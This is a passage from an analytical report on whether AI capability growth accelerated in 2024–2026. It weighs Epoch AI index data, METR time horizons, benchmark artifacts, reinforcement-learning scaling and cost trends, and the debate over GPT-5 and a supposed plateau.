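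Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not quite fair, since the curves minimise different kinds of error and theirs have more parameters. They also judged each curve on the data used to fit it. Epoch AI's test on later data was stricter, but it included no S-curve, so nobody has yet put the two hypotheses through the same test.

### Why several curves survive

Each of these analyses depends on a small number of models. Hundreds of models have scores, but most were behind the leaders when they came out and provide little information about the best available. That left Epoch AI with 17 records in its first analysis and 13 reasoning models in its third for fitting curves with two to four parameters.

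Epoch AI tested how firmly its April data supported the top-ranked curve by leaving out one model at a time. A rival curve stayed on the list of best performers if it beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 models or fewer, one trial is enough to meet that threshold. The method is generous to rivals, and Epoch AI describes it as approximate, but the ranking is hardly settled if removing one model changes it.

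The curves also differ very little over short periods. If the true pace of the reasoning models had risen steadily from 12 to 16 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, a speed-up of a third, the scores would depart from the best straight line by at most 0.6 points, at the two ends. The 90% interval for a single model is several times as wide. At the same rate of acceleration, a record twice as long would show a departure four times as large, so waiting helps more to tell the curves apart than testing extra models from the same months.

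Sharp changes are easier to detect than gradual ones. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a sudden doubling of the pace within two to three months. They assumed a single break, but note that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods.

The choice of curve has little effect on a description of 2025 but a large effect on forecasts. In the example where the pace climbs from 12 to 16 points a year, the straight line and the accelerating curve are 0.6 points apart in June 2026. Two years later they are about 9 points apart, or nearly two doublings of the time horizon at the conversion rate from the index's launch.

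## Whether the speed-up of 2024 is real and how far it extends

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both show faster progress from some point in 2024. Lewis argues that the two measures may share a fault, which would make them no better as evidence than one alone. The tests changed at about the time the first reasoning models came out, and a change of tests can make steady progress look like a speed-up.

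### How a change of tests can bend a straight line

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly for mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Suppose models have two skills, reasoning and general knowledge, and each improves by 1 unit a year until 2024. Developers then concentrate on reasoning, which now rises by 1.5 units a year while knowledge rises by 0.5. The average still rises by 1 unit a year, so an index that tests both skills equally shows no speed-up. If all the new tests are reasoning tests, the index rises by 1.5 units a year instead, an apparent speed-up of 50%. Reasoning did speed up in this example, but the index overstates how general the change was.

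Lewis calculates that the new tests also had about 1.5 times the discrimination, or steepness, of the older ones. This would not distort the measured speed-up if each benchmark's discrimination were estimated perfectly, but Epoch AI's penalty on extreme values pulls the estimates together. Without the penalty, Lewis finds a ratio of about 2. If 2 is correct, a real gain of 1 unit raises the log-odds of success on a new test by 2, and a fit that uses 1.5 counts this as a gain of 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 units. Epoch AI's measured speed-up of 1.85 would then shrink to about 1.4. The true distortion is probably smaller, because estimates made without a penalty tend to be too extreme.

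METR's suite has a similar join. The single-step tasks form a set called SWAA, and nearly all the longer ones come from a set called HCAST. A long task is roughly a chain of steps that must all succeed. The table shows a model that halves its error rate every year:

| Year | Error rate per step | Success at a one-step task | Success at a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 96% | 13% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% | 36% |
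| 3 | 1% | 99% | 61% |

In log-odds, the unit of the logistic curve, each halving of the error rate adds 0.7 on the one-step task, but 1.3 and then 1.0 on the 50-step task. A curve that uses one slope for both kinds of task will understate progress while models are mastering single steps and overstate it afterwards, so a steady trend will appear to bend upwards where one kind of task gives way to the other.

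The bend can come only from the join, not from length itself. Once the best models are working on chains, halving errors each year doubles the horizon each year. The number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time is 17 in the first year, 34 in the second and 69 in the third.

### Whether METR's trend bends at the join

There is some evidence that the two sets of tasks fit together badly. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute. Lewis also points out that Claude Opus 4.6 would, oddly, have had a shorter horizon if it had made no mistakes on short tasks, as one would expect if short tasks discriminate less. But METR has a simpler explanation, that models, like people, occasionally fail at trivial tasks. Research on human reliability suggests a failure rate of one in 100 to one in 200 for such tasks, and the logistic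 curve allows for almost none.

The timing is harder to reconcile with the objection. Lewis says the short tasks make up about the first quarter of the total score, so the pace should pick up once the best models score more than 25%. Epoch AI published the scores and horizons on METR's old suite, and the doubling times in the last column follow from them.

| Model | Release | Average score | Horizon (minutes) | Doubling time since the previous row |
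|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 36% | 5.4 | |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 40% | 8.6 | 350 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 48% | 19 | 200 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | 56% | 39 | 170 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 65% | 91 | 100 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 75% | 289 | 135 days |

GPT-4 was already past the join in March 2023, but the average score rose by only about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 19 points a year from there to Claude Opus 4.5. All of that acceleration therefore happened above the join. The transition may be somewhat gradual, since a model that scores 36% may still fail some of the short tasks, but this probably doesn't explain a delay of more than a year.

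Two checks on the slopes also count against the objection. If short tasks discriminated much less than long ones, removing them should make the fitted curve steeper. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI at ordinary office tasks, refitted METR's 2025 data without the shortest tasks, and the slope fell slightly, from 1.08 to 0.99. The paper mentions this check only briefly and pools all the models, so the check could miss a difference that affects only some of them. In the other check, METR tried a dozen or so ways of fitting the curves and tested them on families of tasks left out of the fit. A single slope for every model predicted best. If the short tasks were very different, weak models should have flatter curves than strong ones, but any such difference seems to be smaller than the noise.

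Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but this does not explain the bend. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates allow for it and, after rescaling, still match METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. However, their method gives every task the same discrimination, so it cannot rule out the effect that Lewis describes.

The objection is therefore weak for time horizons but stronger for the index, where the new tests and the new models arrived together. Separating their effects would require a test that existed well before 2024 and has not saturated since.

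### The one measure without a break

WeirdML comes closest to such a test. It is a single benchmark, so its mix of questions did not change. A straight line fits its scores best, as the objection predicts, but the result would be the same if models had not been trained for this kind of work.

WeirdML has only one year of results from before the reasoning models, which is too little to measure the earlier trend precisely. As a rough calculation, if that year had five evenly spaced models with a typical error of 3 points in each score, the standard error of the slope would be 3.8 points a year. The margin of error would then be more than 7 points a year in each direction, about as large as the whole speed-up on the index, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

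Epoch AI's test on later data could not make up for this. Epoch AI needed four or five points to fit a curve, so its forecasts for WeirdML start in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and every curve was fitted to data that already included the first reasoning models. The forecasts start in June 2024 for the index and January 2024 for time horizons, early enough to show whether the old trend would have predicted what came next. WeirdML is a reason to doubt that every skill sped up, but its record is too short to show that the speed-up elsewhere was an artifact of the tests.

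### Two dates and two sizes

Epoch AI's two estimates of the break do not match. Growth in the index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. If both were smooth rescalings of one quantity, their growth would have sped up on the same date and by the same factor.

Noise could explain why the two dates differ. The 90% interval for the index's break ends on 19 August 2024, less than two months before October. Epoch AI gives no interval for the break in the time horizons, but the table above suggests that it would be wide. The doubling time fell from 350 days to 200, then 170, then 100, so two straight lines could meet almost anywhere in 2024 and still fit fairly well. The two measures also cover different models. Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record on the index in May 2024 but is missing from the published list of time horizons.

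Much of the difference in size seems to come from how far back each series goes. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled every 132 days. The size of the speed-up depends on the earlier period one compares this with:

| Earlier period | Doubling time | Later pace is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (November 2019) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 190 days | 44% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 258 days | 95% |

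The same data can thus give results close to either of Epoch AI's figures. Progress was slow on both measures in the year after GPT-4. That year makes up nearly half of the index's pre-break record, which starts in December 2021, but only about a quarter of the time-horizon record, which starts with GPT-2. The index and the horizons may measure different abilities, but the two figures could differ even if they don't.

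Part of the speed-up of 2024 was the end of a slow period. The best score on the index rose from 109 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year, not far below the 15.5 a year after the break. It then gained less than 2 points in 13 months. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the interval for the December 2021 record runs from 89 to 116. Epoch AI found that leaving out the early models did not change its conclusion much, but without them, the period before the break consists almost entirely of the slow months after GPT-4.

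Time horizons give somewhat better evidence that the new pace is fast even compared with earlier progress. The horizon doubled every 173 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and every 132 days since June 2024, which is about 30% faster. But the early figure depends on tasks that take people a few seconds. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sees two trends in METR's chart but calls the numbers from before 2024 "flaky", because very short tasks are hard to time accurately. If GPT-2's true horizon were twice as long as METR's estimate, the early doubling time would be 202 days and the later pace about 50% faster.

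### Software and other tasks that a program can score

All three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to the new training. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may be less general than its headline numbers suggest. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 safety report that experts disagree about whether reasoning gains extend beyond these two fields, and that most of the evidence comes from them.

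Even within software, the measured pace varies. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public code projects, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for the models of 2024. They suspect that SWE-bench's time labels explain the difference. The labels are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, so they may understate how long a newcomer needs for the easier problems. If a 20-minute problem is labelled as taking 5 minutes, a model that progresses from that problem to a correctly labelled 80-minute one appears to gain four doublings instead of two.

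Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy tasks, although a program still graded the models' work on every task.

METR has since applied the method to other fields. Its July 2025 study of nine other benchmarks found a median doubling time of about four months, with a range of about 2.5 to 17 months. The horizons differed far more in length than in growth rate, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon means little for questions about videos because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the time a person needs to answer them is a poor guide to whether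 a model succeeds.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' time horizons for finding and exploiting security weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. It had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. To keep models comparable, it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what the models can do.

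The earlier estimate of an 8-month doubling time, which rested on even fewer models, was probably too long. The drop to 4.7 months does not mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over the winter, because both figures describe a trend over many months. If both trends started in September 2024, the November estimate implies 1.75 doublings in 14 months and the February estimate implies 3.6 in 17 months. Taken literally, the horizon would have doubled almost twice in the three months between the estimates. The later estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and harder or easier ones could shift the result.

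The cyber trend's doubling time is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's 80% horizons for the same period. The trend cannot show whether progress sped up in 2024, because it starts with the first reasoning models and so gives no earlier doubling time for comparison. METR's median of four months has the same limitation.

### Work that people have to judge

The largest body of evidence on work without an automatic check comes from Mertens and colleagues. They started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and kept those that involve text and on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. The study covers more than 6,000 such tasks, most of which take a person between one and ten hours. People with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, to answers written by 41 models. A rating of 7 or more meant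 that a manager would accept the work without edits.

In the second quarter of 2024, the best models produced acceptable work on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, this had risen to more than 70%. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across task lengths, and newer models brought broadly similar gains in most kinds of job.

Mertens and colleagues also give a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's because success hardly depends on task length in their data. A task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's data, so a small general improvement lets a model complete much longer tasks at the same success rate. A doubling every 2.7 months corresponds to a gain of 0.36 in log-odds a year, or about 9 percentage points from a starting rate of 60%. With METR's steeper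 slope, the same gain would double the horizon only about every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

A steady trend fits these results reasonably well. The separate estimates for each quarter stay close to it, with no obvious jump when reasoning models arrive. But the series begins only a few months before o1-preview, and nobody tested it for a break, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the pace changed. The tasks also leave out much of what changed in 2025. Models received all the information they needed in the prompt, had to answer in at most 700 words, and could not open files or work through a problem with other people.

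Agents also scored substantially lower when METR had people assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Scores judged this way could still be rising just as fast, but METR's result leaves open whether the gains on automatically scored tasks carry over in full.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* finds that scores correlate almost as strongly across fields as within them, using 15 benchmarks and only pairs with at least five models in common. This finding does not fill the gap, because a rank correlation does not measure how fast scores improve. If mathematics improved three times as fast as writing, the models could still come in exactly the same order on both. Epoch AI also cautions that correlations run high when the models are years apart, because a much newer model is better at nearly everything.

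Outside code and mathematics, the evidence shows broad improvement since mid-2024 but cannot show whether it was faster than before. Settling that would require a benchmark in another field that could already separate the models of 2023 and has not yet saturated. Epoch AI says the shortage of benchmarks covering such a wide range of ability is the main limit on its own analysis.

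## Reasoning models as the cause: a one-time gain or a lasting faster pace

Models probably began improving faster at some point in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. The new reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation, but other things changed at about the same time. If it was the cause, the faster pace may have depended on rapid growth in spending, which started very low and could not keep growing so quickly. Forecasters in 2025 expected that growth to run out around 2026, and results are now available to compare with their forecasts.

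### How the training could raise both the level and the slope

Learning to reason at length can raise a model's performance all at once. A pre-trained model has already learned a lot of mathematics but tends to answer straight away. Once reinforcement learning has trained it to work through a problem and check its steps, it gives more correct answers with the same knowledge. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 to a new method rather than to much more training computation.

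A lasting faster pace requires an input that keeps growing. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025, notes that in charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek, accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation spent on reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds about the same amount of accuracy, and the pace of improvement depends on how quickly developers can make those increases.

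OpenAI used about ten times as much of this computation for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three such steps a year would add 13 points, close to the 14 points a year that reasoning models gained. This calculation assumes that the whole gain came from extra computation, though OpenAI may also have improved its method or its training problems.

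### Models that share a base

The best evidence that reasoning training caused a jump comes from comparing pairs of models with the same pre-training. The models' scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Ordinary model | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |
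| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the other pairs probably share a base model too. The average gain is 4.7 points, the same as the jump between Epoch AI's two trend lines in September 2024. The match is this close partly by luck, because some of these scores are uncertain by several points and the two Kimi models came out four months apart.

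The most useful comparison for the slope is between successive OpenAI models. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the GPT-4o base model. From o1 to GPT-5, the index score rose by 7.3 points in less than eight months, a rate of 11.5 points a year. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI's models kept improving after the initial jump at nearly twice the pace of the non-reasoning models, through post-training alone.

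The pairs in the table complicate this explanation. If only reasoning models had started improving faster, pairs released later in 2025 should have wider gaps. When the older of Epoch AI's two lines is extended, the gap between the lines grows from 7.5 points on the day DeepSeek released R1 to 11.4 points on 25 July, when Alibaba released the two Qwen models. But the Qwen models differ by only 5.7 points, so models that answer without long reasoning had evidently improved faster than the older line predicted.

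Reasoning training may still have caused that improvement. Developers can use a reasoning model's answers to train an ordinary model, or apply reinforcement learning without teaching the model to reason at length. Epoch AI warns that its division is imprecise, because developers increased reinforcement learning, written reasoning and inference computation within the same few months.

The kinds of task that improved most also point to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* notes that o1 gained most over GPT-4o on work with checkable answers, and WeirdML, which such training had probably neglected, is the one measure without a break in trend. Some gains spread further, such as o3's ability to work out where a photograph was taken, which OpenAI had not explicitly trained. But few long-running tests cover other fields, so the concentration of gains in programming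 and mathematics is less certain than it looks.

### A break before o1-preview

The timing is the main evidence against reasoning models as the cause. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here…* compares several curves fitted to METR's time horizons, and those with a break in early 2024 perform best. Epoch AI's first analysis of its index put the break in April 2024. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September, so with either date the faster trend includes non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o.

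Several other causes could explain an early break, but they fit unequally well:

- Training on human preferences came too early. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, two years before the break.
- A secret breakthrough could have happened at any time, but several companies would have had to find or copy it without word getting out. That is hard to believe of something important enough to change the pace for years.
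- Better training data fits the date more easily. Developers were cleaning up their text and adding more code, which would help ordinary models too. But such improvements were probably gradual, so they do not explain a sharp break.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may have started before o1-preview. DeepSeek published the group-comparison method it later used for R1 in early 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software engineering that some observers suspected Anthropic of using similar training.

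The last explanation is plausible but unproven. It would reconcile the dates, because the training could have sped up progress before any developer released a model that reasoned at length. The early date is also weak evidence, because fitting two lines that are forced to meet shifts the estimated date of a September jump towards the spring.

### Progress without written reasoning

Another way to estimate how much written reasoning contributes is to test models without it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that time horizons for answers given without a written chain of thought (CoT) have doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. METR lets models write as much as they need, and its horizons doubled every 196 days over roughly the same period. Horizons therefore doubled about once a year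 without written reasoning and about 1.9 times a year with it.

The gap is larger if we use METR's doubling time since 2023, which is 131 days, or 2.8 doublings a year compared with 1 for the slower trend. This suggests that between half and two-thirds of the recent growth came from models' ability to work through a task in writing. The estimate is rough because the two trends come from different tests and the interval for the slower trend's doubling time includes 196 days. METR also let older models such as GPT-4 write and act over many steps, so the gap includes more than the effect of reasoning models.

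### The low-base argument

In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that progress would speed up temporarily. He wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was "small for all players" and that the industry was at a "crossover point", where a new method could produce big gains quickly because it was at the start of its growth. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* gives Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Erdil predicted faster progress in 2025 partly for this reason.

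Such growth has a ceiling. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training computation and its share grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold, which was roughly the industry's rate:

| Year | Total computation | Reinforcement learning | Share | Growth in reinforcement learning over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 40 times |
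| 2 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 100% | 40 times |
| 3 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 100% | 4 times |

After two years the share reaches 100%, and the computation used for reinforcement learning can then grow only as fast as the total. In practice the limit would come sooner, because pre-training needs computation too. Growth slows from fortyfold a year, which is 1.6 tenfold steps, to fourfold, which is 0.6. At 4.4 index points per tenfold step, the contribution of reinforcement learning falls from 7 points a year to 2.6.

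Growth at the rate between o1 and o3 would use up the headroom even faster. With a tenfold increase every four months, a share of 1% reaches 100% in about ten months, and the contribution drops from 13 points a year to 2.6. The earlier gains would remain, so capability would stay above the old trend even after its growth slowed to the previous rate.

In May 2025, Epoch AI similarly expected growth in the computation used for reinforcement learning to slow to the growth rate of total computation within a year or so. It could not be precise because companies publish so little. R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly a fifth of what DeepSeek had spent on pre-training V3, but less than 1% of the computation used in the industry's largest training runs. DeepSeek was therefore not starting from a very low level, although richer companies may have been. Epoch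 AI also warned that suitable training problems might run out before the slowdown, but said that progress could continue if most of the gains had come from better data and methods rather than more computation.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, adds that after the early steps, improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that a developer must increase reinforcement learning computation 10,000-fold to get the gain that a 100-fold increase in inference computation provides. The estimate comes mainly from two charts OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times as much inference computation raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning computation raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The second slope is about half as steep,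 so the same gain takes about four tenfold increases instead of two.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. The slope can also change. In one study, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope would be enough to close the gap Ord describes. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably didn't try hard to save computation on o1 and o3, since reinforcement learning was still a small part of the cost.

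### Whether longer reasoning used up a second reserve

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make use of longer reasoning, which costs money every time a model answers. If developers achieved the gains of 2025 by spending more on each answer, continuing that way would eventually make models more expensive than humans. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examines whether agents' costs are growing along with their time horizons, and finds moderate evidence that even their cost per hour of human work is rising exponentially.

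*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why the cost of running a model can rise. Suppose a human charges $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $3. If a better model completes a two-hour task for $6, the cost has doubled but is still 3% of what the human would charge. Developers can repeat that kind of progress indefinitely. If the model instead needs $30 for the one-hour task, it has lost much of its price advantage, and another tenfold increase would make it more expensive than the human.

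METR's data favour the first description. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* compares the cost of models' successful runs with the cost of human work on the same tasks. For tasks near each leading model's 50% time horizon, the models cost about 3% as much as humans, with no upward trend. It then counts only successes that cost less than a set fraction of human pay. Even when the limit is 1/32 of human pay, time horizons since 2024 double about every three months, almost as fast as with no limit.

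The same analysis explains why Ord's hourly costs are so much higher. Ord took the budget per task that a model needed to reach its full horizon and divided it by the length of that horizon. But a horizon of about two hours depends partly on successes at much longer and more expensive tasks, so the budget has to cover those too. GPT-5's successful runs at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. Across models, the method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

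The 3% figure may be too low, because models tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failures raises the cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but there is still no upward trend. So there is fairly good evidence that rising spending relative to human pay did not drive the growth in time horizons. This evidence does not rule out the low-base argument about training, because a company can reach the limit of how far it can expand reinforcement learning while its models remain cheap to use.

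The cost of reaching a given level of ability is also falling. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch AI estimates the general decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. An ability that requires very expensive reasoning when it first appears can therefore become affordable a year or two later.

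### What happened in 2026

If the headroom ran out around the start of 2026, progress should have slowed towards its earlier pace, which for time horizons was a doubling about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's review of predictions for the year, puts the horizon implied by the long-run trend at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, whereas models doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5 would have reached that level only in late August.

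The index is the better test because one noisy estimate is not enough to answer the question, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

The record did not slow in the first half of 2026. It rose by 12.6 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 15 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the pace had fallen back to the older rate of about 6 points a year, plus 2.6 a year from reinforcement learning, the June record would have been about 159.3. Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, so even this partial slowdown would put the record at the bottom of the interval.

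Extra spending on each answer does not explain the result either. Three of the five record-setting models from GPT-5.2 Pro to Fable 5 are Pro versions, which cost more to use, but OpenAI's ordinary versions gained 5.4 points between GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.5 in April, also about 15 points a year. No model set a new record on the index between Fable 5's release and the end of August. The best model released in that time, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.6 in July, about 2 points below the trend line but still inside its 90% band.

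The forecast of a slowdown by mid-2026 was therefore probably wrong, although the limit it was based on may be real, perhaps because companies had not yet reached it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that companies could scale further by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. If those runs took a fifth of the research budget, for example, this could allow a fivefold increase in training compute without new spending. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase, that would add about 3 points to the index, but only once.

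There are signs that reinforcement learning was already no longer growing from a low base. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI suggested that it was using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Scale AI has a commercial interest in that trend, and its workload reflects demand for data rather than how developers divide their computation.

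If the early headroom had run out, something else must have kept up the pace. The cause may be more efficient reinforcement learning or AI systems that speed up AI research. It may also be pre-training, since SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems that held its pre-training back. We can't tell from the index which it was, because gains from a larger base model and gains from better reasoning raise the score in the same way.

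## What observers said of 2025, and why smooth gains can feel like a jump

Neither of the main measures shows a clear change of pace within 2025, yet observers variously described the year as a stall, steady progress or a sudden leap. The idea that progress had stalled spread in August, after OpenAI released GPT-5. The following winter, programmers who used coding agents increasingly described a leap.

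### August: "just the latest incremental advance"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two days later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it "just the latest incremental advance" in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each looked like a radical improvement on the model before. GPT-5 was barely better than xAI's Grok 4, then a month old, and did worse on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It also still broke the rules of chess and misread pictures. Marcus used "hitting a wall" to mean real progress on some dimensions and none on others. Some faults can persist in this way while the average score over many tests keeps rising.

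The computer scientist David Bader said in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) that "the improvements are slowing down." Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, wrote in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* that GPT-5's main innovation seemed to be a router, a component that decides which of several models should answer a question and how much effort to spend. Rovatsos thought this might amount to an admission that language models could not get much better.

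Cal Newport argued in The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), and in a blog post with almost the same title, that bigger pre-training runs had produced GPT-3 and GPT-4 but brought diminishing returns after that. So companies turned to post-training, starting in the autumn of 2024. Newport compared this to souping up a car instead of building a better one, and expected it to produce better products but no more large leaps.

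The history is broadly right, but the forecast doesn't follow from it, because post-training alone may account for OpenAI's gains from o1 to GPT-5. Newport also quotes Marcus as saying he heard few companies call the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 models. That is his impression, and nobody seems to have surveyed companies about it at the time.

### Why GPT-5 looked smaller than it was

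Much of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-5 with the wrong model. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that people judged GPT-5 against rivals released in the previous few months, whereas they had judged GPT-4 against technology that was one to three years old. The table compares the two generations from start to finish, using benchmark scores from Obsolete and time-horizon growth from Epoch AI. The last row is derived from the first and fourth.

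| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 34 months | 29 months |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44% to 86% | a few points more |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 0% to 67% | 67% to 93% |
| Growth in time horizon | 36 times | 25 times |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 6.6 months | 6.2 months |

GPT-4 had left little room for improvement on the first two tests, which makes the second generation look like a slowdown. On SWE-bench Verified, which was still hard in 2023, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. The time horizon, which has no ceiling, grew by a smaller factor in the second generation, and Obsolete concedes that this may suggest a relative slowdown. But the second generation was also five months shorter, so the monthly pace was about the same.

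Frequent releases had split the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 into small steps. On the index, GPT-5 was about 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 points above o3, which had been out for less than four months. Someone who moved from o3 to GPT-5 therefore experienced about an eighth of the full gain.

GPT-5's router chose the model for users who did not pay to choose it themselves. Willison (2025) quotes the business school professor Ethan Mollick, who observed that these users sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation. In the ranking Mollick used, GPT-5 placed first at its high setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting. Many people who reported on GPT-5 in its first week may therefore not have used the model that the benchmark scores describe.

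### Reasoning gains within the margin of error

In a slide headed "The illusion of reasoning gains", the *State of AI Report 2025* describes the improvements from recent reasoning methods as entirely within the margin of error, according to notes on the report. This looks like statistical support for a plateau.

The finding apparently comes from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, and it concerns small public models, not the frontier. They ran nine models, with 1.5 or 7 billion adjustable weights each, 20 times on the same mathematics tests, changing only the random seed (the number that sets off the model's chance choices). The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME set, which has 30 problems, a single answer is worth 3.3 points. If a model had a 30% chance at every problem, luck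 alone would move its score by about

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 8.4 percentage points

so a published gain of 5 points from one run means little. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, which in this example brings the error down to 2.6 points.

When a group of 1.5-billion-weight models was retested under equal conditions, the gains from further reinforcement learning were too small to distinguish from random variation. But these models started from one that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The retest showed that several research groups had failed to add much to that ability, but it didn't cast doubt on the original gain. o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 points on AIME, a gap too large to plausibly be luck.

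The annual report as a whole did not describe a plateau either. Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*, headed the year "The year reasoning got real", and the summary in Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) reports that capability per dollar was doubling every 3.4 months at Google and every 5.8 months at OpenAI.

### October: fast and steady

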